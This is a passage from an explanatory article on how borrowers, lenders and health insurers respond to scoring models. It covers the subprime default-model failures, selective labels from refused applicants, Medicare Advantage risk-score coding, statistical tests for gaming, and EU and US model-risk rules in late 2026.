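Björkegren and colleagues picked these numbers to illustrate a case in which gaming does a lot of damage. They also gave the anticipating designer exact knowledge of how hard each feature is to change and how widely people's ability varies, which no lender has. The retraining designer, meanwhile, discards all older data at every round. In their online appendix, they let the designer keep it. The pooled records then include rounds in which people gamed each feature, so no feature looks free of gaming. The third rule has an error of 10.1, and with further retraining the error eventually settles at 7.19, close to the anticipating rule's 6.86. But the first two rules are as bad as before, and a lender that waited two years for defaults between refits would use them for four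 years.

The researchers also simulated retraining using their measurements from Kenya of how hard each behaviour was to change, again with only the latest data. The retrained rule came close to the anticipating rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Real people might produce milder swings, since participants in Kenya who saw the standard rule reduced its accuracy much less than the formula used in the simulation predicted.

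### Default models before the 2008 crisis

US subprime lenders, which lend to people with weaker credit, sold about 30% of their new loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio). They couldn't see what a loan officer had noticed in an interview, such as a job that might not last or a house valuation that looked too high. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found in *The failure of models that predict failure* that lenders increasingly ignored such things when they set interest rates. According to an earlier draft (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

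The researchers fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6%, but 13.9% defaulted. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, and from 2003 onwards they were also larger for those who had documented little about their income or assets. A loan officer's own judgement had mattered most for these applicants. As a check, the researchers ran the same kind of test on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors grew rapidly, and the average error was close to zero.

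They then refitted the model each year on all the loans made in previous years. The table shows how many percentage points too low the predictions were.

| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted every year | Refitted, with later house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Retraining removed about two fifths of the error. Falling house prices explain much of the rest, but no lender could have known them in advance. The middle column also overstates how much retraining would have helped, because it uses the full two-year record of loans made the year before. A lender in 2005 would have had complete two-year records only for loans made in 2003 or earlier.

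Borrowers gaming their credit scores doesn't seem to explain the failure. If people had raised their scores just before applying, those scores should have dropped soon afterwards. Rajan and colleagues found that such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model failed most among those with low scores. To foresee the failure, the designer would therefore have had to forecast how lenders would behave once someone else bore the losses, rather than how borrowers would respond.

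Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The models were also unreliable for loans made after 2008, when the private market that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished, so sales to investors can't be the whole explanation either. They argue that the link between a borrower's features and the later events that trigger default, such as a fall in house prices, keeps changing. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable, but did little to stabilise a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

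Rankings of borrowers may hold up better than predicted default rates. *Credit Scores* trains a machine-learning model to predict default over eight quarters, so it always tests the model on data two years newer than the training data. The model ranked a person who later defaulted as riskier than one who didn't about 91% of the time, and this barely changed during the 2007–2009 crisis. A widely used credit score averaged about 85% and did notably worse in the crisis. However, no lender was using the new model to make decisions, so nobody had a reason to game it.

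### The applicants who leave no record

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. The mortgage models failed partly because applicants whom loan officers had turned away in the 1990s never entered the data.

Suppose Elm, an imaginary lender, has 1,000 applicants who look identical on paper, but 800 have a 5% chance of defaulting and 200 have a 30% chance. Elm's loan officers interview everyone and turn away 150 of the riskier group. Of the 850 people who get loans, 55 default, so a model fitted to Elm's records predicts a default rate of 6.5% for applicants like these. Elm then starts selling its loans and stops the interviews. It approves all 1,000 applicants, and 100 of them (10%) default, even though the applicants are no different from before.

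Retraining would eventually correct this mistake, because Elm would see the extra defaults, but it can't correct mistakes in the other direction. Suppose Elm charges 10% interest and has the same costs as Alder, so it breaks even on a group of borrowers when one in ten defaults. If its model predicts a 6% default rate for a group whose true rate is 12%, Elm makes the loans, sees the defaults and stops lending to that group after the next retraining. If the model predicts 14% for a group whose true rate is 8%, Elm refuses them all and never learns their true rate. After several rounds of retraining, most of the remaining large errors will be about people Elm wrongly refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a lender goes on refusing 90% of applicants even though all the applicants would have repaid.

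Elm could find these errors by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose 20,000 people a year in the second group apply for $1,000 loans, and Elm approves 2% of them.

| True default rate | Expected defaults among the 400 test loans | Elm's result on the test loans | What Elm would earn in a year by lending to all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, as the model predicts | 56 | −$9,600 | −$480,000 |
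| 8% | 32 | +$4,800 | +$240,000 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as 56 versus 32 defaults, so 400 loans are enough to show whether the model is badly wrong about this group. A lender with many small groups would need a test for each. Similarly, if Elm had skipped the interview for a few hundred randomly chosen applicants and still interviewed the rest, it would have measured the 10% default rate before changing its policy.

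The test also harms borrowers. If the model was right, 56 of them end up with a default on their credit files. A cheaper method is to check bureau records two years later to see how refused applicants repaid other debts, but people whom every lender refused may have none.

Random approvals also show only how people behave under the current rule. If Elm starts approving everyone in the second group, riskier applicants may find ways to look like members of that group. Elm would have to keep tracking the group's defaults after the change.

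### Medicare's payment formula

Health insurers in the United States adapted to a scoring formula, and the government then revised it. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, lets members join a private plan instead, and 55% of those eligible did so in 2025. The government pays these Medicare Advantage plans more for members it expects to need more care, which it estimates with a risk score based on the diagnoses in each member's records. A plan that records more diagnoses gets more money, whereas doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every condition.

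In its yearly report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare (MedPAC) estimates that plan members' scores in 2024 were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes the gap to more thorough records, fraudulent records and other causes.

The government phased in a new formula, called V28, between 2024 and 2026. MedPAC projects that plans' scores will be about 10% too high in 2026 before Medicare cuts them all by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. The cut leaves them about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which costs $22 billion a year.

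As well as refitting the formula, V28's designers tried to reduce the effect of differences in how plans and doctors record diagnoses. The government fits its formula to people in traditional Medicare, where plans have no influence over the records, so refitting the old formula alone would not have revealed anything about how plans were recording diagnoses.

A uniform correction like the 5.9% cut takes too much from some plans and too little from others. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding raised scores by less than the cut lowered them, while eight companies had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare.

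Who joins matters even more than how plans record diagnoses. MedPAC estimates that $57 billion of the extra payments in 2026 will come from favourable selection, meaning that people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plan manages their care. The formula's data come from people who stay in traditional Medicare, so a refit can't show what those who joined plans would have cost there. Elm has the same problem with the applicants it refuses.

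Altogether, MedPAC expects Medicare to spend $76 billion (14%) more on plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, down from an estimated 20% more in 2025. It attributes most of the fall to V28 and to new data showing that scores had grown more slowly. Even so, plans adjusted their bids and kept a record amount of the money that pays for extra benefits.

These estimates are disputed, even within the government. Leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published their own figures on coding early in 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from an industry lobby group, says the CMS analysis puts the coding gap at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, was still defending the commission's work in September, according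 to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*.

CMS is also trying to check the diagnoses themselves. In November it proposed audit changes that it thinks could recover about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

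### When retraining is enough

Retraining can keep up when behaviour changes slowly compared with the time it takes to see an outcome. A model fitted to two-year defaults describes people who borrowed at least two years ago. If the default rate at a given score rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, the refitted model's predictions will be about half a percentage point too low, which most lenders could tolerate. But if a trick spreads among applicants in three months, it will have done its damage long before the first complete data arrive. Car insurers can retrain sooner because many claims appear within months, whereas life insurers may wait many years.

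For retraining to work, small changes in the rule must also lead to only small changes in behaviour. Published cut-offs often break this condition, because moving one by a few points can change who finds it worthwhile to game the score. The simulated designer made the problem worse by moving each weight from one extreme to the other. Keeping older data limits such swings, but it also makes the model slower to adjust to a lasting change like the one in the mortgage market.

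Retraining quickly helps little if the outcomes that would correct the model are missing, as they are for refused applicants and for members of Medicare Advantage plans. A lender also can't rely on learning from its mistakes if the first version of a rule could ruin it. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed only a day, so no retraining schedule would have been fast enough to stop the fraud.

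## What each view recommends for a deployed score

Alder, the imaginary lender that sets interest rates by card balance, and Cedar, the imaginary car insurer that gives discounts for careful driving, could each hire a researcher from any of the four fields. The advice would differ by field at every stage.

### Before launch

A researcher in strategic classification would first measure how easily people can game each feature. Alder could pay a few hundred customers to show a low card balance next month, much as Björkegren and colleagues paid Kenyans to change how they used their phones. It could then check bank statements to see where the debt went. If some people can hide a debt in a day and others can't hide it at all, Alder should give balances less weight than its old data suggest. Cedar would rely less on the mileage drivers state and more on the mileage a device records.

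A researcher in causal scoring would use the same payments to find out whether lower balances make customers less likely to default. Alder would choose at random which customers to pay, then compare their defaults two years later with those of the customers it didn't pay. If the paid customers cut their balances but defaulted just as often, rewarding low balances would not prevent defaults. Cedar could get an answer sooner, but it would have to count claims as well as hard brakes.

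The priority in performative prediction is to keep a comparison group. Alder could keep charging a random tenth of its applicants the old flat rate of 10%, and store every prediction with its date. An insurance economist would also want records of the people who never become customers, so Cedar should keep a record of every quote and every device offer that someone turned down.

### While the score is in use

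The views differ on how often to change the scoring rule. A designer who has already allowed for gaming would keep the rule and monitor how much people change each feature. A designer who follows performative prediction would wait for the outcomes of the latest version, then refit the model on both the new and older data.

Where regulators allow it, an insurance economist would advise Cedar to run the random price test adapted from the Alcoa study. A researcher in causal scoring would vary the rewards instead, perhaps rewarding drivers in one region for driving less at night and drivers in another for speeding less.

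### When defaults rise

Suppose the model predicted that 5% of Alder's low-balance customers would default, but 8% do. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift from outside causes, such as a recession, from drift that the model's own use produces. Alder's comparison group can help separate the two, because customers on the flat rate gain nothing from a low balance. In that group, the default rate rose from 5% to 6% among people with low balances and from 15% to 18% among people with high balances. One of the three extra points therefore probably comes from the economy, and the other two from the score. Alder then splits its low-balance customers by how their balances came to be low.

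| Low-balance customers | Number | Default rate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had low balances before launch | 600 | 6% | 36 |
| Lowered their balances after launch | 100 | 18% | 18 |
| Joined after launch | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| All | 800 | 8% | 64 |

The people who lowered their balances default as often as high-balance customers in the comparison group. If they had been typical high-balance customers, lowering their balances made them no less likely to default, whether they paid down the debt or moved it elsewhere. Strategic classification and causal scoring both suggest giving balances less weight. An insurance economist would examine the newcomers more closely, since they seem to know something that isn't in their files, and might offer them smaller first loans.

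Refitting the model without this split would raise the predicted default rate for all 800 customers to 8%. Under Alder's pricing rule, the 600 long-standing low-balance customers would then pay 8.7% interest, although their own risk justifies about 7.4%. Some would leave for another lender, and the average risk of those who stayed would rise again.

Some changes in the data don't require a new model. If the 200 extra customers had also defaulted at 6%, only the mix of customers would have changed, which Fybish and Susnjak call a covariate shift. They call a change in the relationship between features and outcomes a concept shift, and this is what makes Alder's predictions wrong.

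If claims rise among Cedar's discounted drivers, Cedar should check when each driver returned the device. A rise that starts the month after the return suggests drivers have gone back to their old habits. Retraining the model wouldn't correct this if the new data also came from monitored drivers.

| View | What to measure | What to change | What it costs | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
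| Strategic classification | How easily different people can move each feature | Weights and cut-offs | Some accuracy if few people game; extra effort for good risks | Defaults that the lender's own interest rates cause |
| Performative prediction | Outcomes under different versions of the rule | The model, when to refit it, and the decisions based on it | Worse terms for some people during trials; a long wait for outcomes | The reason people's data changed |
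| Insurance economics | Who buys at each price, and what they later cost | Prices, the choice of cover, and who gets an offer | Random price differences; lost sales | Existing customers who learn to fake a feature |
| Causal scoring | Whether changing a feature changes the outcome | Weights, in favour of changes that make people safer | Large experiments; the loss of some useful predictors | False entries for a true cause |

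### Tests for gaming in live data

Testing for bunching above a cut-off requires only a count of applications at each score. Birch, the imaginary lender with a single cut-off, normally has 50 applicants in every five-point band. Suppose it announces a cut-off of 640, then finds 80 applicants between 640 and 644 and only 20 between 635 and 639. About 30 of the 80 have probably moved up, but Birch can't tell which 30, or whether they gamed the score, improved, or had help from a loan officer. If Birch raises the cut-off to 650 and the bunch moves with it, people are clearly responding to the rule. The lack of a bunch proves little, because a lender that sets prices on a smooth scale gives nobody a reason to stop at a particular number. The test would find nothing there even if everyone gamed the score.

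**Verified and self-reported data.** Cedar could check the odometers of 500 randomly chosen drivers a year after they forecast their mileage. Suppose they forecast 8,000 miles on average and drove 9,500. Some of that 1,500-mile gap is honest error, so Cedar needs the same figures for drivers who joined before mileage affected the price. If those drivers' forecasts were 500 miles too low on average, mileage pricing probably accounts for about 1,000 miles of the gap. Cedar should also check how much the error varies between drivers, because adding 1,000 miles to every forecast works only if everyone understated by that much.

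Verification also can't detect gaming that produces accurate records. A borrower who raises their bank balance with a relative's money still has a genuine bank statement.

Alder could test whether customers respond to its rule by making small random changes to it. For example, it could offer a random half of 20,000 customers a $50 fee discount for keeping card balances low, without changing anyone's interest rate. Suppose 53% of the customers with the offer show low balances, compared with 50% of the others. With 10,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so people are responding to the offer.

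It is much harder to find out whether the response is gaming. If the extra 3% really became as safe as other low-balance customers, the group's default rate would fall from 10% to 9.7%. Alder would need about 155,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall that small. A smaller lender would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether people's total debts fell along with their card balances.

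### What a sudden rise in score shows

A lender can also check whether borrowers default more often than others with the same score if their scores rose just before they applied. Suppose 5,000 borrowers scored 700 when they applied. The 1,000 whose scores had risen 40 points in the previous three months default at 6%, and the other 4,000 default at 4%. Chance would rarely produce this gap in a sample of that size, but it often would if the groups had 200 and 800 borrowers.

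The gap shows that a score of 700 makes the first group look safer than it is. But scores also move by accident, so the gap doesn't show that anyone gamed them. A card company might report a balance just after payday one month and just before it the next, or an old missed payment might drop off the file. If a borrower's true quality hasn't changed, and 660 and 700 are equally noisy measures of it, the best estimate is their average, 680. If risk is spaced as it is on Alder's scale, about 5% of people who belong at 680 would default. Accidental movement could therefore explain half of the two-point gap, and adverse selection could explain some of the rest.

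The gap also doesn't show that these borrowers failed to improve. To find out whether they did, the lender needs the default rate of similar people who stayed at 660. If that rate is 6.3%, as the spacing of Alder's scale implies, the borrowers whose scores rose are barely safer than before. If it is 9%, their default rate has fallen three fifths of the way to that of the 4% group.

The average may also combine two kinds of borrower. Suppose bank statements show that 500 of the 1,000 reduced their total debts, while the other 500 only moved theirs. The first group defaults at 4% and the second at 8%. A lender that charged everyone whose score had recently risen for a 6% default risk would overcharge the first group by about 1.2 percentage points, or $120 a year on a $10,000 loan. The second group would also avoid the surcharge once they learned to raise their scores four months before applying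 instead of three.

### Where the advice conflicts

The disagreement is clearest for income. A researcher in causal scoring would give it a large weight because it affects repayment, while a researcher in strategic classification would give it a small one because it is easy to overstate. Alder could resolve this by checking payslips.

Suppose checking an applicant's income costs $15, and someone who overstates income costs Alder about $570 on a $10,000 loan, the same as a customer who hid card debt in the earlier example. Checking 1,000 applicants costs $15,000, so the checks pay for themselves if they stop at least 27 people who overstate their income. In that case, the score can still give income a large weight.

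But having to prove income also burdens honest applicants. An employee can easily send a payslip, while someone who works for cash or for a dozen clients may have nothing to send. If Alder refuses everyone who can't prove an income, it will lose good risks. The paperwork also adds to the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe. Alder could accept tax returns or a year of bank deposits instead, but checks would take longer and perhaps a few more false claims would get through.

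Retraining can also undo a rule that accounts for gaming. An analyst refitting the model to current data would raise any weight that the designer had lowered for the reasons Frankel and Kartik give, so Alder can't follow both the advice to retrain and the advice to lower weights. It should judge the lower weight by the errors the whole rule makes in use, and record the reason for it so that nobody raises it again by mistake.

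Cedar has to decide whether to correct for people's responses or encourage them. If it wants to price unmonitored driving, it should correct for the extra care drivers take while the device is on. If it wants to prevent crashes, it should keep the device on and reward that care. Fybish and Susnjak describe an argument by Khosrowi that neither approach is satisfactory. Designers who welcome people's responses may let their hopes shape the model so much that its predictions can't be trusted, while those who cancel out every response may lose the useful ones. Cedar can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping two estimates for each driver, one with monitoring and one without, and charging the lower price only while the device is in the car.

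### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the main EU or US rules on credit and insurance models clearly requires a company to test how people respond to its score. Some call for monitoring that could reveal the effects of those responses.

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover both uses. Car insurance isn't on the list, so these duties would apply to Alder in Europe but not to Cedar. A credit score stays high-risk even if other functions are added to it, according to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*. Fraud-detection systems that EU law provides for are exempt, according to a recital in *AI Act Documents*,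 so a lender might face fewer duties for a tool that catches false applications than for the score itself.

The EU's high-risk duties for these uses have not started, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private company's score already in use by then stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. The article on existing systems doesn't specify whether refitting the same model on new data counts as a significant change, so some lenders may have a reason to keep an old design.

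Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep automatic logs, and make sure the systems are accurate and robust. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires lenders and insurers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use such systems. That assessment is about harm to the people scored, and a lender could complete it without measuring whether anyone games the score.

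Article 15 of the Act comes closest to requiring a test. Developers of systems that keep learning after launch must reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule could cover a lender whose high rates cause defaults that then seem to justify higher rates. It is less clear whether it covers applicants who hide their debts, or a model that staff refit once a year.

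US banks have guidance instead of binding rules. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), good practice includes comparing a model's predictions with what happened, and monitoring the model as clients, products and markets change. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys from another company, which is how most banks get credit scores. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

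A bank that compared predictions with outcomes would notice if its model predicted that 5% of a group would default and 8% did. But if high interest rates based on the model's predictions caused the predicted defaults, the bank would miss the problem because the predictions would still match the outcomes. The regulators suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that performs badly, but they don't ask banks to find out whether borrowers' responses caused the problem.

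The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, adopted a bulletin on AI in December 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* describes it as neither a model law nor a regulation. Twelve states have since tried out a questionnaire that examiners can send to insurers, which isn't a new law either, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* points out. California will require insurers to assess how AI, climate change and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

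In the August draft of its questionnaire, NAIC (2026) asks insurers how they test high-risk models for drift, accuracy and unfair discrimination, and how they monitor them after launch. The association planned to adopt a final version at its fall meeting. The draft's definition of drift covers any loss of performance caused by differences between new data and the training data. This would include losses caused by gaming, but an insurer could answer fully without knowing whether its customers had caused the drift.

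At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best suggested looking at what a company does when a model drifts, such as changing a threshold, limiting the model's use or adding human review. Any of these could be the wrong remedy if the company doesn't know why the model drifted.

The draft also lists about two dozen types of data, including income and driving behaviour. For each type a model uses, the insurer must report whether the data came from inside the company or from a vendor. It doesn't have to report whether customers supplied the figures themselves, or how easily they could change them.
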